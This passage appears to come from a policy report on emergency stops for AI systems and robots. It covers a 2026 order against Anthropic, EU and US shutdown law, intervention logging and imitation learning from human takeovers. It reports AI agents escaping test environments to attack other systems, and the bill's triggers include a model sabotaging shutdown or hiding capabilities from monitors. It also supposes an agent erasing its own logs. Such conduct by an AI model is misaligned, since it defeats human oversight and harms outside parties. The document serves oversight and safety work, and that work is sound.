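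On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

Anthropic was technically able to stop the models, but it could not stop them only for the people named in the order. The government's authority was less clear, because it used an unpublished export-control directive and did not state the legal basis. It cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

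The absence of harm is weak evidence against a stop, since a bypass can be dangerous before anyone exploits it. Anthropic's point about other models is stronger, because if people could get the same help elsewhere, the stop removed little danger while cutting off every legitimate user. The government could have answered by publishing its findings or, if they were secret, showing them to an independent evaluator. Without such an evaluator, outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified.

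Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. The government loosened the restrictions in stages starting in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organization that uses it, known as the deployer. Under Article 14, the builder must let the people overseeing the system halt it "in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has "reason to consider" that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use.

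If an employer's software for screening job applications started rejecting almost everyone over fifty, the employer would have to suspend it without waiting for a regulator or for proof of discrimination. Reaching a safe state would also require finding the applicants it had already rejected and holding the vacancies open while a person reviews their applications.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

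Perez criticizes the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. He examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven have binding requirements for stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to restart.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would give the government a stopping power designed for AI. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917.

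Lieu's text, dated July 13, applies to companies that offer AI systems through an online service and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The systems must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These limits appear to exclude a developer that only publishes its weights for download, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

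Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as throttling the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Voluntary standards for shutting down a system would be due after 180 days, so companies might have to build that capability three months before seeing the government's advice on it.

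The power to order a stop begins when the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
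- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two kinds require no damage, so the government could act before anyone dies. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. An agent that reorganizes a customer's files when the customer only wanted one renamed has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them.

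The triggers also exclude conduct during structured testing, so a company does not face a shutdown order for testing its model properly. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were under test at OpenAI, and the bill does not specify whether an incident still counts as testing once the system has left the test environment. A clearer rule would end the exemption as soon as the system affects anyone outside the test.

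Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their consent. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must check this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. This check is stricter than the one in the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo company that had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the model, but Perez notes that the order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had.

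Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong and makes a restart possible, but the dangerous model still exists and somebody has to guard it.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide.

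Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the higher penalty would equal a year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so paying might be cheaper than stopping. The Attorney General could ask a court to make the company stop, but that takes time. The bill also exempts technical defects from penalties if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. Read literally, this exemption could let a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency escape any penalty by repairing it afterwards.

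The bill would probably not have authorized the June order against Anthropic. A user's bypass of a safeguard does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident, so the government would still have had to rely on export controls. But the capabilities the bill requires might have helped, because the government could have accepted a much narrower stop if Anthropic could have suspended the pattern of use involved in the bypass.

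The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. When Perez reviewed US law in October 2026, Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### California's proposals

California may act sooner. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch for certain AI systems. Newsom had vetoed a bill containing this idea two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). He changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their testing environments and attacked other organizations' systems.

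The agencies published their recommendations on November 18. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

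Waiting for a company to refuse lets the people who know the system best decide first, but it takes time, and companies seldom refuse outright. They may investigate for a week, or they may decide that a test can continue, as OpenAI's staff did after an alert in June. The law would need a deadline after which inaction counts as refusal.

Three other recommendations would make the shutdown power more useful:

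- Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The federal bill allows 15 days, by which time a software agent may have finished whatever it was doing.
- Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The federal bill requires them to maintain the capability but does not specify a drill.
- The state would consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

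The recommendations do not themselves give anyone the power to stop AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

### How broad the power should be

The first argument for a broad power to order stops is that courts decide slowly. Someone also has to notice a threat and find out how to disrupt it before asking for an emergency order. Perez concludes that existing institutions can stop systems once public harm is visible, but cope badly with catastrophes that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

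Developers also have reasons not to stop a system, since they would lose revenue and customers and would in effect be admitting publicly that something is wrong. The people at risk may be outsiders whose losses do not appear in the company's accounts. An official who doesn't depend on the developer can give those losses proper weight.

Many services may depend on one model, so a sudden shutdown can create new dangers far from the original incident, for example if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent referrals or a warehouse uses it to direct its robots. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But a company that receives an order need only notify users as soon as practicable, and some users may learn of the shutdown only when the service stops responding. Essential services therefore need their own tested backups,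 whatever the law provides.

A government could also abuse the power, for instance to punish a company that criticizes it or to help a competitor. The June order does not prove abuse, but abuse would be hard to detect in an unpublished directive with no stated legal basis. The federal bill provides for a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline, and it exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. There is a stronger case for keeping a method of bypassing safeguards secret than for keeping the reasons behind an order secret.

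False alarms are the most predictable problem, and their cost depends on how long a stop lasts. The threshold for pressing an emergency stop applies here too: stopping is justified when the probability of harm exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the total cost of a needless stop and H is the cost of the feared harm. If withdrawing a model needlessly costs its users $20 million a day and the feared harm is $10 billion, the threshold for a one-day stop is about 0.2%.

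| Length of stop | Cost if needless | Probability of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $60 million | 0.6% |
| 19 days | $380 million | 3.7% |

In an invented example where one warning in fifty is real, a three-day stop is worthwhile but a 19-day stop is not. This supports letting officials order a short stop on limited evidence but requiring much better evidence to prolong it. The argument is weaker for models that essential services rely on, because the first hours without them may do the most damage. For those models, the initial order should normally throttle or restrict the model rather than stop it, if that would contain the danger.

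### Testing the safeguards

A two-person rule requires two people to approve an action, as US forces do with nuclear weapons. Whether it helps with emergency stops depends on whether a needless stop is worse than a missed emergency. Suppose each official wrongly supports a stop in 10 percent of false alarms and wrongly opposes one in 10 percent of real emergencies, and that their mistakes are independent. Compared with letting one official decide, requiring both to approve a stop would reduce needless stops from 10 to 1 percent of false alarms, but would increase missed stops from 10 to 19 percent of real emergencies.

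| Who must agree | Needless stop in a false alarm | No stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two | 19% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring both officials nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies, even before counting the time it takes to reach the second official. The two-of-three rule looks best, but the officials may all rely on the same intelligence briefing, in which case they would tend to make the same mistakes and the second and third opinions would add little. It is better to let either official start a short stop and require both to extend it. Both should also have to approve a restart while the order is in force, since a wrongly delayed restart is usually less harmful than a dangerous one.

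An expiry date prevents an emergency order from remaining in force only because nobody lifts it. After the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in July 2013, Canada's emergency rules on unattended trains ran only until the end of that year. For an AI model, an order might last 72 hours unless officials renew it. An unsafe model could return to service because somebody missed the renewal deadline, so expiry should end the government's prohibition without restarting the model, much as resetting an emergency stop does not itself restart the machine. The company would still have to decide to resume operation and would be accountable for that decision. Officials should need new evidence for each renewal, or they could extend a short order indefinitely.

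Review is useful only if it is independent of whoever ordered the stop and finishes before a mistaken stop does its harm. The federal bill's five-day reconsideration is fairly quick, but the Secretary who gave the order also hears the objection. An independent court can review the order later, though the company could have lost its customers by then. An independent technical panel with access to secret evidence could give an opinion within the first 72 hours. Such a panel would have helped in June, when the parties disagreed about testable facts, such as whether other public models had the same abilities.

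### When a system may restart

A restart needs criteria because pressure to resume begins as soon as the stop takes effect. The main technical change in June was a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Blocking that bypass was a clear but narrow test, since users might find another. A stronger test would have independent evaluators try many variations of the attack.

The US grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. It cleared the aircraft to fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and regulators had set new pilot training requirements. Few AI incidents would justify such a long stop, but similar conditions for restarting would suit AI systems. Before a restart, the company should identify the cause, correct it, show that the correction works, and prepare the people who will operate the system. If nobody can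 find the cause, the company could restart with the dangerous capability disabled.

Someone also has to check that the company follows the conditions. When a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen designed to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt. An AI company allowed to restore a model "with enhanced monitoring" could similarly do very little monitoring.

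A staged restart limits the damage if the correction fails, but each stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a fault still appears once in 10,000 sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A trial of 1,000 sessions would reveal the fault only about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a trial of 30,000 sessions. A first week without incidents among a few trusted customers is therefore weak evidence that the system has no rare faults. It is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because trusted customers are unlikely to attempt it. Before each stage begins, the company and the regulator should agree on which conditions would halt operation again and who may order a halt without asking anyone else.

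## What should be recorded about an intervention

An intervention record describes what happened before an override, who acted, what the system did and how it resumed. To decide whether a stopped machine may restart, people need to know why it stopped and how it responded. Witnesses can describe what they saw, but they can't tell whether a robot took 0.5 or 0.7 seconds to halt.

### What a useful record contains

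The record should include four timestamps: when the hazard appeared, when the person gave the command, when the system received it, and when the hazardous motion ended. The intervals between them show whether a delay came from a slow human reaction, a poor radio link, or weak brakes.

These gaps are accurate only if the clocks agree. If a handset's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of the robot's, a command that takes 0.15 seconds to arrive will appear to have arrived before it was sent. Devices can synchronize their clocks over a network, and the record should state the largest remaining error.

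Nobody knows when a hazard will appear, so the robot must already be recording. A pre-trigger buffer holds, say, the last 30 seconds of sensor data, continuously overwriting the oldest data until an intervention freezes it. At 20 megabytes a second, the buffer takes 600 megabytes, while recording a full eight-hour shift would take 576 gigabytes. The buffer also keeps most of the working day out of the permanent record.

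Here is an invented record from the warehouse, where a colleague stops a robot with a radio handset.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | 14:03:07.200, worker stands in the aisle 4.0 m ahead (ceiling camera) |
| Command | 14:03:08.900, stop button on handset 3 |
| Receipt | 14:03:09.130, watchdog trips 0.25 s after the handset's last message |
| Standstill | 14:03:09.830 |
| Clock error | At most 0.01 s between devices |
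| State | 1.6 m/s, normal load, automatic mode, software version 5.2 |
| Buffer | 30 s; scanner reports a clear floor throughout; wheels do not slip |
| Who acted | Shift lead |
| Stated reason | "Robot wasn't slowing down" |
| Outcome | Robot stops about 0.3 m from the worker; no injury |
| Restart | 14:09, by the shift lead after checking the load; same software |

The colleague took 1.7 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, an unremarkable delay. But her command never reached the robot, which stopped only because the watchdog's countdown ran out. With twenty messages a second, a working link would have delivered the command within 0.05 seconds. The lost messages delayed the stop by at least 0.18 seconds, or 29 centimeters of travel.

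The robot then took 0.70 seconds to stop, although a robot in good condition needs 0.50 at that speed. This added another 16 centimeters to the stopping distance. Since the load was normal and the wheels did not slip, worn brakes are the most likely cause.

The scanner is the most serious problem. Suppose its protective zone reaches 1.3 meters ahead. The worker was 0.9 meters away when the watchdog tripped, but the scanner was still reporting a clear floor, so the main safeguard had failed. The robot went back to work six minutes later without anyone testing the scanner. Without the record, the warehouse would probably have counted the incident as a successful emergency stop.

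Investigators need an equivalent record for a software agent. "Standstill" is then the time of the last action that any system carried out for the agent, which may be later than the model's last output. The record should also include the text the model had read, the commands it requested, the credentials it used, and the versions of the model and the program running it.

Companies should also record decisions not to intervene, including which alerts staff dismissed and why. A log that starts only when somebody stops a system would leave out choices like the one OpenAI's staff made in June to let a test continue.

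### Keeping the recorder out of the way

A machine should stop first and save the record afterwards. If a robot's software saved an entry before passing on each stop command, the delay would normally be a few milliseconds. But a busy disk might take two seconds, and the robot would travel 3.2 meters in that time. If the disk were full, the robot might not stop at all. The recorder should instead monitor the stop circuit through a one-way connection, so that no fault in the recorder can keep the motors running.

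A control panel should never prompt for a reason before stopping the machine. The person who stopped it can explain later, and "it looked wrong" should be an acceptable answer.

It is safe, however, to block a start when the recorder is faulty. Under the version of Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, from the UN body UNECE, that came into force in January 2023, the driver cannot switch on the automation unless the recorder works. If the recorder fails during a trip, the car prompts the driver to take over. A warehouse could similarly let a robot with a broken recorder finish its delivery but not begin another.

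### Protecting the record from loss and alteration

If an emergency stop cuts power to the recorder as well as the robot, the last few seconds of data can be lost before they are saved. A separate recorder with its own battery avoids this. UNECE requires a car's recorded data to be retrievable after a severe impact and without the main power supply.

A separate recorder also protects the evidence from the system under investigation. An AI agent with permission to delete files might erase its own logs just to free up disk space. The program that carries out the agent's requests should therefore write the log through an account that the agent cannot use. Investigators can also keep the agent's own explanation, but they should label it as the agent's because it may be wrong.

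Write-once storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Chained hashes make tampering detectable. A hash is a short number computed from data in such a way that altering the data almost certainly changes the number. In a chain, each new hash also covers the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing record 5 changes h₅ and every later hash. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, or delete the newest records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. If the recorder sends its latest hash and record count to an outside organization every minute, an intruder could rewrite or delete at most the last minute of records unnoticed.

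Hashes cannot restore a lost record, so the site also needs a copy elsewhere. They also do not ensure that an entry is accurate, so if a faulty scanner reports a clear floor, the hash chain preserves that error.

Even a well-protected record is useful only if the company discloses it. Cruise had video of one of its taxis dragging a woman in San Francisco, but its first report to the federal safety regulator left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

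### What the law requires

Existing rules differ in what companies must record and how long they must keep it.

| Rule | What it covers | Retention | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, control systems | Data on an "intervention" and versions of uploaded safety software | Five years after the upload | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behavior | Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
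| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Applies from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as hiring |
| UN Regulation 157 | Overrides, takeover requests, emergency maneuvers, collisions and failures | Until newer entries overwrite them, subject to national law | In force |
| California's rules for test vehicles | At least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision | Three years | Approved April 28, 2026 |

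The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, does not define "intervention", so it is unclear whether pressing an emergency stop counts as one. Its clause on protection against corruption uses the word for interference with software or hardware, whether legitimate or not, while its maintenance clauses use it for an operator's work on the machine. The five-year period for the log starts with a software upload, which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of software changes. On that reading, a manufacturer could comply with the log requirement without recording emergency stops.

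The regulation also allows both kinds of data to be used "exclusively" to show a national authority, in response to a reasoned request, that the machine complies. Taken literally, this would stop an employer from using the required log to discipline a worker, but it might also rule out using the log to investigate an accident. A company that wants to learn from interventions should probably keep a separate record with its own stated purpose.

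Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the general requirement does not mention human overrides. Articles 19 and 26 require builders and deployers to keep the logs that are under their control.

The July 2026 amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements, including those of Article 19, into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, cautions that the practical effect will depend on how the Commission words them. Drafting them would be a good opportunity to state whether a human stop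 belongs in the log.

UN Regulation 157 requires a car's recorder to log which control the driver used to override the system (steering wheel, brake, accelerator or off switch). It must also log when the car reduced or suppressed the driver's input, which could show that a driver tried to intervene and the car did not fully respond. Each entry must be traceable to the software version in use at the time.

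The regulation requires timestamps to be accurate only to within one second. A car traveling at 130 kilometers per hour covers 36 meters in that time. This accuracy is usually enough to establish who was in control, but not how quickly the brakes responded.

In June 2026 the UN adopted broader rules for automated driving that require a data recorder and continuous reporting of how vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes UN guidance from April that also recommends storing vehicle movements and sensor information around events such as collisions. A recorder that saves data only when there is a collision would not capture the near miss in the warehouse, where a person stopped the robot in time.

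### Why disengagement counts compare companies badly

California used to make companies that tested self-driving cars report every disengagement, meaning each time the driver or the car switched off the automation. People often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Suppose two companies test identical cars that need a driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which adds ten precautionary takeovers. Company B tells its drivers to wait, which adds only one precautionary takeover, but they miss a fifth of the real failures.

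| | Takeovers per 10,000 miles | Miles per takeover | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 11 | 909 | None |
| Company B | 1.8 | 5,556 | One in five |

Company B looks six times better because its drivers are less careful. A driver who never watches the road may produce no disengagements at all. Publishing a ranking based on disengagements also gives companies a reason to discourage interventions.

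The counts also covered only part of each company's driving, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not require disengagement reports for cars operating under deployment permits. A robotaxi company could therefore expand its commercial service without adding to its count.

The California DMV dropped the reporting requirement in the rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary interventions and provided no "meaningful safety insights".

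Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies with testing permits file monthly reports on several kinds of event, starting 120 days after the rules take effect:

- **System failures.** Companies report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably, along with the time, place and cause. They must include a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.
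- **Immobilizations.** For driverless cars that get stuck, companies report how long the car stood before a person drove it, how staff tried to move it, and whether it obstructed emergency services.
- **Hard braking.** Companies report braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second if it cuts the speed by at least 3 meters per second. This applies on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

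They also report the miles driven, separately for cars with and without a test driver.

The new failure count should be harder to distort through precautionary takeovers, but the company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. If the car misjudges a cyclist's path even though every component works, the company might not report the takeover. The braking reports partly fill this gap because they use a measured threshold, but they leave out slower streets, where cars often meet pedestrians and cyclists.

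The immobilization reports measure the time until a human driver, on site or remote, moves the car, so they may omit long stops that end when the car drives on by itself. Most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended that way.

### The case for recording and the case for restraint

Accident investigators need records because witnesses often can't see the causes. In the fatal Tempe crash, the car's data showed that Uber's software had held back emergency braking for one second. Records help only if they capture the right details, since timestamps accurate only to the nearest second could have hidden this delay.

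Records can also show that a stop keeps working. If 300 recorded stops all meet their time limit, a site can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such stops are late. But many of these stops will involve a slow robot in an empty aisle. To learn about emergencies, the site has to separately analyze the stops made at full speed and with a heavy load.

Assigning responsibility is a more contested reason for keeping a record. A record can protect an operator by showing that the machine did not respond to her command, or that she had only half a second to act. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts saw the car recorder's main purposes as monitoring safety and identifying when the automation was in control. They accepted that others might use the data to settle liability but did not make this a primary goal. If only the company can read the record, it may disclose the operator's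 mistakes but not its own, so the operator and an independent investigator need access too.

The same data can expose workers to surveillance. A log that names everyone who stops a robot also shows where they were and when, and a manager could use it to rank staff by lost production. Keeping only the seconds around an intervention and storing names separately both reduce this risk. UNECE has a similar provision for vehicle crashes. Where national law requires it, data downloaded after a crash must omit the date and anything that identifies the vehicle or its user, and give only the time relative to the crash.

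Fear of blame could make the stop less effective by leading workers to press the button later or not at all. In the earlier example, a worker who expects a reprimand for every false alarm waits until the chance of injury is about one in 21. If only one false alarm in ten led to a reprimand without named records, her threshold would be about one in 200. A log that identified her every time would raise it back to one in 21.

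Companies may also worry that a record will help someone sue them. That is one reason to make recording a legal duty, since otherwise a careful company takes on more legal risk than one that keeps no evidence. But a duty doesn't make people write candidly. "Brakes felt weak again" is useful to both an engineer and a plaintiff's lawyer, so staff may learn to write something vaguer, such as "stopped as a precaution".

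Detailed logs also create a security risk. They may contain camera images, an agent's passwords, or places where radio stops fail. An intruder could use these to get into other systems or to sabotage a robot where people would struggle to stop it. Recorders should remove passwords, encrypt the rest, and delete it when the retention period ends.

Storage also costs money. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data requirements would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a good reason not to store continuous video from every vehicle, but a much weaker reason not to keep 30 seconds around each intervention.

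Security and cost are reasons to collect less. Objections about surveillance, blame and lawsuits mostly concern who can read a record and what they may do with it, so companies and lawmakers can address much of the problem by restricting access and use.

### How aviation protects people who report

Airliners record cockpit conversations, which is more intrusive than logging a button press. US law limits how others can use the recordings. The National Transportation Safety Board may not publish the audio, but it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use the recordings to fine them or take away their licenses. Courts can still obtain recordings for lawsuits under certain conditions.

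Many near misses become known only if someone reports them. In 1975 the FAA started a program to collect such reports, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details from them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported the incident within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

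The before-and-after comparison is clearer in Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic control received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before.

The protection cannot explain the whole increase in reports, because the same law made reporting compulsory. But a duty to report is hard to enforce when only the controller knows about a mistake, so the protection probably contributed a lot. The figures don't show whether flying became safer.

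The comparison with a warehouse is also imperfect, because a robot can log a stop automatically and nobody has to volunteer that it happened. The warehouse needs people to press the button without hesitation and to give an honest reason afterwards. The aviation figures support the aim of getting honest reasons more directly than the aim of getting people to press the button.

Anonymity is also harder to provide. If a warehouse has only two shift leads, removing the name from a record hides very little. The company could have a joint safety committee or an outside body hold the names and release them only after a serious injury or when there is evidence of recklessness. Managers would see the technical data but could not use stops in performance reviews. This would protect a worker who stopped a robot unnecessarily, but not a safety driver who streamed a television show while on duty.

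A company with many warehouses could test whether such protection makes people more willing to intervene by introducing the rules at a randomly chosen half of its sites and staging the same hazards at all of them. If staff at the protected sites press the button sooner, that would be direct evidence that the rules work.

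## How machines learn from human interventions

When a person takes over from a robot, the record shows what she did in a situation the robot was handling badly. Developers can retrain the robot on such records. Research on this grew out of imitation learning, in which robots copy people, because a robot trained only on good performances often cannot recover from its first mistake.

### Why demonstrations are not enough

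In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task and a program learns a policy that predicts the person's action in each situation. Suppose a colleague steers the warehouse robot down the middle of an aisle a hundred times. The recordings contain almost no examples of a robot 30 centimeters off center, because she rarely let it drift that far. After a small steering error, the trained robot is in a situation its demonstrations hardly cover, so it is likely to err again and drift further.

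*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly a learned policy's errors can add up. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations the demonstrator encountered, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε, but grows only with Tε if the policy can recover. For example, when ε is one in 1,000, a robot that never recovers from its first mistake makes on average about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, while a robot that recovers at once makes 0.1 and 0.2.

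Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the situations that the robot itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A policy trained only on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to get free.

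### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger works less well with human experts because it asks them for actions while a partly trained policy is partly or fully in control. If a driver turns the wheel and the car responds only some of the time, she may overcorrect, making her steering a poor example. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the expert watch the robot, take over when she thinks it is in danger, and keep sole control until she hands control back. The program adds only her actions during these takeovers to the training data.

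Kelly and colleagues tested three methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The behaviorally cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Each policy drove only about a kilometer, so these results are weak evidence. A car that averaged three accidents per kilometer would have about a 5 percent chance of driving one kilometer without any.

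A robot can also learn from takeovers when to ask for help. Kelly and colleagues used several neural networks as the policy and measured how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the driver took over. They set a threshold by averaging this figure over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in situations below the threshold than in situations above it. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes the system Sirius-Fleet, which also uses intervention labels to train models to predict trouble.

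Kelly and colleagues consider human gating unsuitable for tasks where people cannot notice danger and react quickly.

### Copying corrections with extra weight

Corrections usually make up a small part of the data, so a program that treats every sample alike may learn little from them. Weighted behavioral cloning addresses this by choosing the policy π that maximizes the average of:

w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

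Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action a in situation s, and w is the sample's weight. To give a group of samples a chosen share of the training signal, the developer sets each sample's weight to that share divided by the group's share of the data. If 50 of 1,000 samples are corrections and should make up half the signal, each gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The other 950 get 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 each, so a correction counts 19 times as much as any other sample.

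Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used a finer version in a system called Sirius. They gave no weight to the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, because their operator took that long to react. They also kept the original demonstrations at their natural share. In an invented set of 1,000 samples with five takeovers, the weights would be:

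| Kind of sample | Number | Share of training signal | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 50 | 50% | 10 |
| Original demonstrations | 300 | 30% | 1 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | 75 | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 575 | 20% | 0.35 |

In simulation, Liu and colleagues got the best results when human corrections made up half the training signal. With a smaller share, the policy made too little use of the corrections, and they suggest that a larger share left too little variety in the data. They also used interventions to decide which recorded attempts to store. On a simulated nut-assembly task, they kept 500 of more than 3,000 attempts, discarding those with the fewest interventions, and the policy did at least as well as when it was trained on all of them.

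Liu and colleagues report success rates 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on a real robot arm than the best earlier methods. The real arm's tasks were inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The researchers tested each policy on the arm 32 times, so a measured success rate of 80 percent would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

### Treating the intervention as a penalty

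Copying works poorly if the person's correction is itself poor. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has made a good decision to intervene, but a car that copies her will learn to brake at the last moment. It would do better to avoid the situation altogether. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore use the timing of the intervention as the training signal. The step just before an intervention earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes the expected total:

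r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later penalties count a little less. The robot learns to act so that people rarely need to intervene. RLIF deliberately uses the effect that Orseau and Armstrong tried to remove, in which interruptions taught their robot to stay indoors.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods using simulated supervisors of varying skill. In one task, a two-legged figure had to walk, and a score of 100 matched a strong reference policy. With a supervisor whose own walking scored only about 20, the results were:

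| Training method | Final score |
|---|---|
| RLIF, with interventions when the robot's action was clearly worse | 103 |
| RLIF, with interventions at random times | 19 |
| HG-DAgger | 12 |

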